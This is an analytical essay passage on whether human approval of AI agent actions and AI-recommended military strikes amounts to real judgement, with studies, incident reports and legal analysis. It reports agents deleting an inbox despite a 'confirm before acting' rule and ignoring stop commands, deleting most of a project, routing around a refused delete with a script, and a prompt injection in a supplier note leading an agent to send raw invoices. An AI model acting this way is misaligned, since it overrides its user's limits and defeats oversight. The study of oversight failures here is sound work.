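Anthropic tested attention more directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

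Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command and 910 approved it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

The fall in refusals is consistent with approval fatigue, and the engineer, at his sixtieth request, would belong to the group in which about one person in twenty refused. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor randomised when that command appeared, those who got through fifty requests may have been faster clickers from the start. More strikingly, about five in six testers who had answered few requests also approved a clearly dangerous command, which fatigue can't explain.

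The 13.6 per cent may not hold for real work. The testers had no project to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. People probably take more care with their own company's database. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and their command was supposed to be obviously dangerous, whereas the engineer's looked much like the fifty-nine before it.

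Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it published the study while making an automated check the default in place of most human approvals. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Nobody appears to have replicated the study independently. An outside team would need to see the commands and the screens to judge how obvious the danger was.

Even so, human approval would look dependable only if the result were very wrong. If people working on their own projects were four times as likely to reject the command, they would still approve it nearly half the time.

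The closest independent comparison, from another part of Yan's experiment, is more encouraging. In it, 34 people approved or rejected each of 18 actions in the assistant's simulated day. Eleven actions were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it. The participants approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and blocked about 60 per cent of the others. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, so people can evidently exercise some judgement in much less time than the officer had.

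Two features of the experiment probably helped its participants. The requests described each action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of the actions should have been refused, so participants had regular practice in refusing. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many good ones, which is closer to real use and to the conditions in which people trust automation too much. We can't tell from the two studies how much each difference matters.

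An action can also go beyond the task without being dangerous. Thirty of the 34 participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let the assistant announce publicly that its user was travelling. However, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked it to.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

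More than three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, a high approval rate could reflect a sensible routine of approving harmless requests quickly and saving attention for risky ones. Anthropic's testers did not take this extra care when a dangerous command appeared. Either they would have been more careful with their own files, or people overestimate how reliably they notice risky requests.

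*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Its survey of 203 developers found that 64 per cent often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. So a developer can review the code carefully and still approve the commands that produced it without close review, although a command may do harm that never appears in the code.

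Knowing about the dangers of agents did not seem to make developers review their actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or another worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that circulating warnings would improve approvals, though it doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

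### Checking the wrong thing

A person can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed. The researchers explained in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions, so participants had a reason to look further.

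Participants usually exercised judgement. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden fault and a usable result, the participant did some extra checking. But in only 35 did the checking produce evidence that could have exposed the fault, and in five of those the participant misread it. Participants corrected the fault in 28 tasks.

In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Testing could help only if the participant first considered that the code might mishandle refunds.

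Participants who missed a fault rarely suspected it. In 34 of 43 such tasks, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 on those where they fixed the fault. An obvious failure seemed to make them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The latter group contained six people, so the effect may not be real.

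These participants were reviewing finished code, where a bug is often reversible. The same mistake would do more harm in the engineer's position. If he had stopped at the sixtieth command and asked the agent whether it was safe, that check would have been vague, and the agent might have said yes. It would have been more useful to ask whether the database had a backup, but he would have had to think of that question himself. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a user is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility.

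An agent's choices can also narrow what its supervisor looks at. In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing others. The pages contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Viewers could skip the recording if they disagreed with the agent's actions, and letting it run counted as approval.

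People did better supervising an agent than acting alone against ten of the sixteen designs, equally well against four and worse against two. For preselected settings, the share of people who avoided the trap rose from 33 to 80 per cent with an agent. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which had done best of the six agents in an earlier round. But the people supervising also helped by ending tasks when the agent did something unexpected.

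The drawback was that they considered fewer options. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Anyone asked to confirm an action runs this risk, because the request directs their attention to the proposed action and away from the alternatives.

When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, the viewers almost always examined the request. These requests were rare and the stakes were easy to understand. The researchers did not plant bad orders to see whether the viewers would refuse them, so this is evidence that the viewers paid attention, but not that they judged well.

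### Two cases of deletion

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, to see how approval fails outside experiments. Some reports described weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. In 105 reports, the user's review, or its absence, contributed to the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request shown to the user did not make the command's effect clear, and a few reports belong in both groups. Among cases where it was known whether the user could recover from the harm, 40 per cent involved permanent loss, total or partial.

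People tend to publish disasters, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often approvals go wrong. We also can't conclude from them that switching requests off is more dangerous than answering them badly, because we don't know how many people do each. The counts do confirm that some of the losses happened through requests that a user could not have understood from the screen.

In one of the reports, a user of the coding agent Cursor switched off the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear away duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had approved deletion in general, for the purpose of removing duplicates. As with the engineer's instruction to tidy the servers, this permission did not extend to deleting the project. The user contributed to the loss by taking away the step at which someone might have noticed the deletion, but did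 not authorise the loss.

In the other case, described by Yan, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and did not stop when she told it to. None of the four views would count these deletions as authorised. No one confirmed them, and although she had given the agent access to her email, her only relevant decision in advance was that it should not act without her approval.

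Her instruction failed because it was only a message to the agent. In Claude Code or Codex, the program around the model requests permission and waits for an answer before it runs the command. A confirmation step can protect people only if something enforces it even when the agent doesn't follow instructions.

### When a program gives the approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new sessions of Claude Code on most individual and team subscriptions. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Another program now approves many commands that a person would once have had to confirm.

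A program's approval might carry out a decision that a person has made, although it is not itself a confirmation. A manager can let her assistant approve any invoice under £100, and those approvals count as hers. But the assistant can also notice an odd invoice, ask about it, and be held responsible for a careless decision. A program can't be held responsible for anything, so any authority behind its approval has to come from a person.

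An automated check is more like an airport scanner, which can detect a reason to stop a passenger but is not the source of his permission to fly. The airline gave him that permission when it sold him the ticket. Passing an automated check likewise doesn't authorise a command. If the check had failed to flag the command that deleted the customer database, the engineer's general permission still would not have covered the deletion.

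A user can give broader authority by choosing the automated check deliberately. She would need to know that a program is now answering in her place and have a rough idea of what it lets through. It is less clear that someone authorises anything by leaving a default alone. Anthropic notifies users who have not chosen a setting, and a person who reads the notice and carries on has arguably made a choice. Someone who dismisses it unread has made no decision about what the agent may do. (Whether the company's terms would bind her anyway is a legal question.)

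If the purpose of approval is to prevent losses, whether people exercise judgement may matter less than which method catches more mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 800 dangerous commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that the check allowed. If independent researchers found similar results, it would be hard to justify asking people about every command on safety grounds. It would also be hard to justify it on the ground that a person ought to decide, because most of the people in the test seem to have approved the command without making any decision about it.

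Combining screening by a program with approval by the user does not necessarily solve the problem. A third group in Yan's experiment had a program that handled some actions itself and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and the participants approved 46 per cent of them. People who know that a program has already filtered the requests might assume that the ones they see are probably fine, though the experiment did not test this.

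Anthropic found that people approve most dangerous commands, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both can be right if people examine an occasional serious change more carefully than a routine request that follows dozens of others. The evidence from plans and from Operator's rare requests weakly suggests that they do.

An automated check might well have saved the database at the engineer's company without anyone having to exercise judgement. If the check had missed the command, the company would have lost its records without even a nominal confirmation.

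## How the law treats a confirmation that was only nominal

A lawyer would ask whether the officer's and the engineer's approvals counted as decisions or authorisations, and who has to bear the guilt or the loss. Branches of law differ on both questions, and the answer to one often doesn't settle the other. For example, a bank customer who approves a payment because a fraudster lied to her has authorised it, but her bank may still have to refund her.

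### What an attacker must check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Some states, including the United States and Israel, have not ratified the treaty. But Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that the duty to verify was already law when the treaty was drafted.

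The duty concerns effort, not results. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the Red Cross writing in a personal capacity, explains that an army need not own the most advanced sensors, but must use the best means reasonably available and get more information if it is in doubt. Bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law. When a target appears suddenly, the army may use a faster procedure with criteria set in advance, as long as the procedure still allows real precautions.

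The officer probably counts as someone who decided upon the attack, since it would not have happened without her approval. Very little was feasible for her in 30 seconds, so she can argue that she did all she could. Her army can't make that argument as easily. The time limit was part of the circumstances of war if it existed because a launcher might fire at any moment, but if it existed because the system had other targets queued, the army had created the difficulty and could have removed it.

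Quéguiner thinks each link in a chain of decisions carries its own level of liability. On this view, intelligence services are liable for unreliable information, while decision-makers are liable for choosing badly when the information was sound. This would place much of the fault for the strike on whoever supplied the one-line summary.

Armies have not settled what the legal duty requires of a commander who has only seconds to decide on a machine's recommendation. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The usual legal principles apply, but the article reports finding no published Australian doctrine on how to apply them to such a recommendation.

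If the army breached its duty, the state may owe compensation. The officer's approval counts as the state's act, however little thought she gave it, because Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do. But the international lawyer Marta Bo points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that a failure to verify is not in itself a crime under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). To convict someone, a prosecutor would have to prove a war crime such as attacking civilians.

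### Whether a court could convict the officer

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, as published by Public.Law, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a circumstance means awareness that it exists.

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, discusses a case very like the officer's. An uncrewed aircraft misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle and requests permission to fire, which its operator gives. Coco concludes that the operator would probably not be guilty of attacking civilians at the ICC, because an operator who believes the machine's identification doesn't know that the target is civilian and so doesn't intend to attack civilians.

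Under the Statute's rule on mistakes of fact, an operator's honest mistake is a defence even if it was unreasonable, though judges may infer from a very foolish mistake that it wasn't honest. The officer would therefore have a defence even if 30 seconds had been enough time to check and she hadn't tried to.

Prosecutors could try to overcome this problem, but their options are weak. They could argue that she was wilfully blind, meaning she realised the vehicle was very probably civilian and avoided finding out so that she could deny knowing. Coco knew of no ICC ruling that accepted this argument, and it doesn't fit an officer who had no means of finding out. They could instead charge her with causing excessive harm to civilians, but they would have to show that she had actually judged the harm excessive, and her screen gave her no information on which to base that judgement.

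The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness, which it defines as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach. The ICC has been stricter. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the judges in the *Katanga* case declined to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk.

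Bo has argued for including some kinds of risk-taking. In a 2021 article, which the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021) summarises, she argues that this would better capture the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack. But she thinks even the wider standard would usually fail when people work with machines, because the machine changes what they perceive and know. Coco explains that recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and that someone with automation bias may trust the machine too much to notice that it could be wrong.

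Suppose one officer trusts the system completely and approves the strike at once, while another suspects that the vehicle is a lorry but approves the strike anyway. Only the second could be reckless, even though only she exercised any judgement. An army that taught its officers never to doubt the system, as the US Army largely did with its Patriot crews, would make them harder to convict.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider an offence based on negligence, or even one that requires no guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Never having doubted would no longer help a defendant charged with negligence, since the test is what a reasonable person would have noticed. A negligence offence would probably still not cover our officer, because a reasonable person with the same screen and 30 seconds might well have approved the strike too.

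### Whether a court could convict her commander

If the commander had known the vehicle was a civilian lorry and let the officer approve the strike without telling her, he could be guilty even though she was innocent. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. This resembles the poisoning cases in which a parent used an unwitting child or spouse. But the commander in our case knew no more about the vehicle than the officer did.

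The commander may have known how often the system was wrong. Suppose that one match in ten was a civilian vehicle and that he expected his officers to approve a hundred strikes. He could not know which strikes would kill civilians, but he could be practically certain that some would. Even if this means he was aware that the deaths would occur "in the ordinary course of events", the crime of attacking civilians also requires the attacker to intend civilians to be the object of the attack. Scholars disagree about whether foreseeing their deaths as a certain side effect is enough. Coco notes that ICC judges have treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent. A commander who kept using the system after repeated reports of dead lorry drivers would therefore be much more likely to be convicted than one who had only accepted an error rate on paper.

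Command responsibility looks more promising at first because it can rest on what a commander should have known, a much lower standard than intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also have resulted from his failure to control the forces properly.

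But Article 28 applies only if the forces committed a crime, and Coco doubts that an officer who lacked intent committed one. If she didn't, her commander isn't liable under Article 28, even if he caused her ignorance by giving her a bad screen. The weapon can't count as the subordinate instead, because on the usual view only a human being can be one. A few scholars would treat the machine's wrongful attack as enough, but courts have not adopted their view.

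On the facts given, the ICC would probably convict neither of them. The legal responsibility gap here differs from the moral one, because we may still be able to blame the commander morally for a reckless procedure even though no existing crime fits what he did.

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks this is less troubling than it sounds, because soldiers already make honest mistakes, such as attacking a vehicle they take for an enemy tank, without committing crimes. He would worry only if weapons with more autonomy produced more unpunished harm than human soldiers do. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we shouldn't accept the existing accountability gap as inevitable, and that people too often use the word "mistake" for failures of a whole system. She also rejects the comparison between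 human and machine errors, since people and machines produce many errors together.

Shereshevsky's point about scale also counts against Heller's comparison, because unpunished deaths could increase even if each decision became more accurate. Bo's reply is stronger on scale than on the officer's guilt, because punishing honest mistakes would not make the errors less systemic.

Bo knew of no prosecutions over AI-assisted targeting when she wrote in 2025. She expected future cases to depend more on failures to supervise and on foreseeable risk, and warned that courts might put too much responsibility on operators. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), she had proposed that it is fair to convict someone for failing to stop an attack only if that person had a clear duty to act and was capable of doing so. The officer had the duty and a button, but didn't know enough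 to judge when to use it.

### Decisions about people

European data protection law is strict about nominal confirmation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, but they come with safeguards such as a right to human intervention. A company that adds a person to the process therefore has a reason to claim that its decisions are not solely automated. Guidelines on Article 22 from European data protection authorities address this by requiring the person's involvement to be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

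In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app, in effect dismissing them, after its software flagged signs of fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff had reviewed the cases. On appeal, Uber failed to show what the reviewers did or what qualified them to do it, and the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The decisions therefore counted as automated, and the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber's system had reached them.

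Under this ruling, the outcome depends on the quality of the confirmation, which the company must prove. The reviewers' names on a record were not enough. But the court did not make the reviewers personally liable. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data is responsible for an unlawful decision, so treating a confirmation as empty doesn't shift blame onto the person who gave it.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender refused her a loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, both firms could have escaped Article 22 of the GDPR, SCHUFA because it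 made no decision and the lender because a human there made it.

The Court's reasoning closely fits the officer's strike. Her system only described a vehicle and she made the decision, but she relied almost entirely on that description. If targeting law followed the SCHUFA approach, the match itself would be the important decision, and the people who built and approved the matching process would have to justify it. The GDPR can't require this, because it doesn't cover national security or military operations of this kind.

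The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also permits more automated decisions than EU law does, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and get a human to intervene. British companies can therefore often acknowledge that a machine made a decision, so they have less reason to pretend that a human reviewed it.

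Neither version of the test would help the engineer, because the agent's command was not a decision about a particular person. But the database contained customers' records, so its destruction was probably a personal data breach. The GDPR requires organisations to take measures, appropriate to the risk, to protect personal data against accidental loss and to be able to restore access after a technical incident. A regulator would ask his company why it had no backup, and his approval would be a poor answer whether or not he had read the command.

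### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight itself as well as its results. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The Article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

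Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biological features. The user may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work if it would be disproportionate, which includes some of the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

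The word "separately" matters more than the number two, since two people who rely on the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. The rule is still the clearest example of a law under which one person's confirmation is not enough to authorise action on a machine's output.

Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

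Even then, Article 14 doesn't determine whether a particular confirmation was valid. If a recruiter clicks "reject" on every candidate that a well-designed system marks as weak, the provider may have met its duty to make oversight possible even though the recruiter didn't exercise any. The rejected candidate would still have to rely on something like Article 22. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the Act would be of little help to the officer or the engineer.

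### A deceived customer's yes

In data protection, the person harmed by a nominal approval had no part in giving it, so it would be unfair to bind her to it. Payments are different because the money lost usually belongs to the person who confirmed the payment, and the bank acted on her instruction.

In 2018, a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her account at Barclays to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She thought she was keeping the money safe. She later argued that Barclays should have noticed the signs of fraud and refused to pay. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no such duty. She had given a clear instruction herself, and a bank must normally carry out its customer's instructions without asking whether they are wise. (The Court left open a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money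 back.)

Philipp knew that she was sending money and how much, but she was mistaken about her main reason for sending it. The Court accepted that a fraudster had deceived her, but her instruction was still valid between her and the bank, which had not lied to her. Her case differs from that of the dry cleaners' customer, whose signature did not bind her because the cleaners' own assistant had misdescribed the form.

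The Court distinguished Philipp's case from one in which a dishonest agent, such as a company director, tells the bank to pay out the company's money. An agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for, so a bank with good reason to suspect fraud must pause and check. A software agent makes this distinction harder to apply. If it proposes a payment under a false description and its user approves the payment through the bank's normal security checks, the bank will probably treat the instruction as the user's own. The user would then be in Philipp's position, even though her own software had misled her.

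British regulators have since changed who pays for the fraud, but not what counts as an authorised payment. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose this protection, unless she was vulnerable. The sending firm may also deduct up to £100 from a claim. The scheme covers only payments within the UK, so it would not have helped Philipp, whose money went abroad.

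The change separates the two questions more clearly than any other rule discussed here. The customer authorised the payment, so the bank was right to make it. But the firms can see patterns across many accounts that she can't, and making them pay gives them a reason to warn her or block the receiving account. The same approach could protect other confirmers without denying that they said yes.

### Contracts that nobody reads

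American contract law had rules for software agents long before today's agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to include a program that places or accepts orders by itself. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract between their users even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. A confirmation is therefore not always needed, because the user's authorisation can come from the decision to use the program.

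If the engineer's agent had ordered a thousand new servers from a supplier's automated sales system, and he had approved the order without reading it, his approval would be further evidence that the company had agreed. But section 14 might well bind the company even if the agent had never asked for his approval.

Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 could use this rule on a site that takes the order immediately. If the site first shows her the order and asks her to confirm it, she probably can't, even if she clicks without looking.

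A nominal confirmation therefore moves the risk of the error to the shopper because she had a chance to catch it, whether or not she used it. This is reasonable for an order form with one number on it, but would be much less so for a long script that the user couldn't understand. A court could decide that a screen showing such a script offered no real opportunity to correct anything.

The rule protects an individual from her own errors in dealing with another party's program. It would not clearly help the engineer with the thousand servers, because his own agent made the mistake and his company is not an individual. Section 10 leaves such cases to other law, including the ordinary rules on mistake in contracts.

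The agent's provider can try to protect itself with a clause in its terms of service that makes users responsible for every action they approve. Subject to any legal limits on such clauses, this would help the provider if the engineer's company sued it over the deletion. But the clause would not show that the engineer had exercised judgement, and it could not bind the company's customers, who had never agreed to it.

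### Immunity for the person in charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 largely avoids holding the nearest human responsible. Once an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is its "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company that took responsibility for the car's safety when it was authorised. An Act from 2018 makes insurers compensate people injured by a self-driving car, so victims don't have to show that anyone in the car was at fault.

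The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must still arrange things like insurance, and she must take over if the car tells her to. If she doesn't, she loses her immunity once the time allowed for taking over runs out. She would also have no immunity in a test car that relied on her to watch the road, as Uber's did in Tempe.

An officer who confirms strikes could not automatically claim the same treatment. The user-in-charge is immune because the law doesn't expect her to monitor the driving, whereas the officer is asked to confirm so that she will judge the target. The Act does expect the user-in-charge to take over when the car hands back control, but the authorities can approve such a car only if they are satisfied that its warning is noticeable and gives her enough time to prepare. Additional Protocol I sets no such minimum for someone approving a strike, so a prosecutor or an inquiry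 would have to work out afterwards whether 30 seconds had been enough.

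## How to tell whether a confirmation is genuine

An investigator can find out whether the officer was in a position to judge the request, and how often people in that position stop a bad one. Both are indirect evidence of whether she exercised judgement, which he can't observe.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check of this kind for banks that use software agents. A bank that claims a person approves every important action would have to support the claim with its approval logs. The logs should show reviewers taking time over requests and sometimes changing or rejecting them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that works alone and asks for help when it is unsure, whatever the software settings are. The scheme is a working draft, and the paper lists as an open question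 which log patterns show careful review.

### Six tests and the records they need

Philosophers and campaigners have proposed conditions for authorisation, which are easier to apply if we ask what record would show that the person confirming the action met them.

A confirmer needs evidence that doesn't rest on the machine's conclusion. For the officer, this might be live video of the road. An investigator would want a saved copy of her screen, a log of anything else she opened, and the source and date of each item.

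She also needs enough time, and logs of time are easy to misread. In Yu and colleagues' study of code review, people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work approved 27.9 per cent of it in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. They asked for changes half as often, yet took longer to respond, probably because the work waited longer in a queue and not because they examined it more closely. A log should therefore record when the confirmer opened the evidence as well as when the request arrived. Even then, an interval of ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone compared the vehicle with the video, though an interval of two seconds can show that nobody did. To decide how much time is enough, an army could give trained officers similar decisions under different time limits and find the limit beyond which their accuracy stops improving.

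A training certificate is weak evidence of competence. The confirmer's recent results on cases with known answers would be better evidence, as long as the machine was wrong in some of them. The record should also show that somebody told the confirmer how often the machine makes mistakes, and in what conditions.

To find out whether a confirmer has a real power to refuse, an investigator has to check whether refused acts went ahead by another route, and whether people who often refused got worse appraisals or lost their posts. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If an engineer refuses a delete command and the agent writes a script that does the same thing, the refusal has not prevented the deletion. The effort of refusing matters too. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, points out that if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it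 takes one, people will approve by default.

The request should state the consequence. The engineer would have learned far more from "This deletes the customer database, which has no backup" than from the command. An investigator can read the saved request and ask a sample of confirmers what they thought would happen if they said yes.

The consequences of an action can depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. The request is bad only because of how the file was made, which an ordinary approval screen doesn't show.

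Finally, the approval must cover exactly the act the machine carries out. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the real tool, file and recipient instead of the agent's description of them, and checking again if any of these change after the person approves. A similar rule for strikes would tie each approval to one vehicle and give it an expiry time, so it couldn't carry over to another vehicle that stopped in the same place. A log would record which approval each act relied on.

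The officer fails the tests for information, time and the statement of consequences. The engineer does better, because he had plenty of time, could refuse without penalty as far as we know, and approved the exact command that ran. But someone could pass all six tests and still press "approve" without reading, because the tests can show only that a person had the opportunity to judge. To learn whether people use that opportunity, we need to know how many bad requests they catch.

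### What a yes is worth as evidence

A reviewer's approval is good evidence that a request is safe only if the same reviewer would probably have refused a dangerous one. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and reviewers refuse 3 per cent of the 99,000 harmless ones. They then approve 96,030 harmless requests. How strongly an approval indicates safety depends on how many of the 1,000 dangerous requests they also approve.

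| | Reviewers catch 13.6% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests approved | 864 | 100 |
| Harmless requests approved | 96,030 | 96,030 |
| All requests approved | 96,894 | 96,130 |
| Dangerous share of approved requests | 0.89% | 0.10% |

Before review, a request had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Approval by the weaker reviewers lowered this to 0.89 per cent, so their approval was almost no evidence that a request was safe. Approval by the stronger reviewers lowered it to about 0.10 per cent.

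Only the 13.6 per cent figure was measured, in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The 1, 3 and 90 per cent figures are assumptions. If more requests were dangerous, both final percentages would rise, but the weaker reviewers would still remove only about a tenth of the danger and the stronger reviewers about nine-tenths.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. The weaker reviewers refuse 136 dangerous requests and 2,970 harmless ones, so about 4.4 per cent of the requests they refuse are dangerous, more than four times the rate among all requests. An organisation that treats refusals as a nuisance ignores this information.

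To use this calculation, an organisation has to know its own catch rate. It can't learn this from ordinary requests if nobody knows which were dangerous, but it can estimate the rate by planting requests it knows are dangerous. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. Hsu and colleagues propose the equivalent for banks, in which the software would occasionally show reviewers a wrong proposal and block it even if they approved it.

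The test needs a fairly large number of planted cases. A reviewer who misses one dangerous request in ten would still catch thirty in a row about 4 per cent of the time, so thirty successes would not quite rule out a catch rate of 90 per cent. The planted cases also have to be as hard as the real ones. An officer who notices that a screen has labelled a bus as a rocket launcher might still fail to recognise a lorry with a tarpaulin over the back. Testers should also count refusals of good proposals.

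Hsu and colleagues report no trial of their proposal and ask whether such tests would predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also call for safeguards against using the results to punish reviewers. An employer who learned that its reviewers caught one dangerous request in seven could improve the screen, but it could also keep the figures to blame reviewers later.

### How many acts one person can judge

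One Israeli officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, a person can confirm 1,440 acts in an eight-hour shift without breaks. If we assume a proper review takes 15 minutes, the same person can confirm 32.

At 15 minutes each, the fifty targets a day that Shereshevsky imagines would take 12.5 hours to review, which two people could do in one shift. The thousand strikes in 24 hours that commentators attributed to the American campaign against Iran would have taken 250 hours, or 32 people working full shifts. Finding that many qualified people might be hard, and others would have to gather the evidence for them. But these numbers are small for a large army, so one that gives each target 20 seconds has usually decided not to provide more reviewers or not to slow down.

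A military could also review fewer targets. Shereshevsky and his co-author Yuval Shany discuss two legal rules that might have this effect. Under the first, a strike based on a machine's recommendation would be presumed unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. The second would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high-value" is hard to define, and that either rule could tempt the defending side to hide more of its forces among civilians.

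### Options the confirmer never sees

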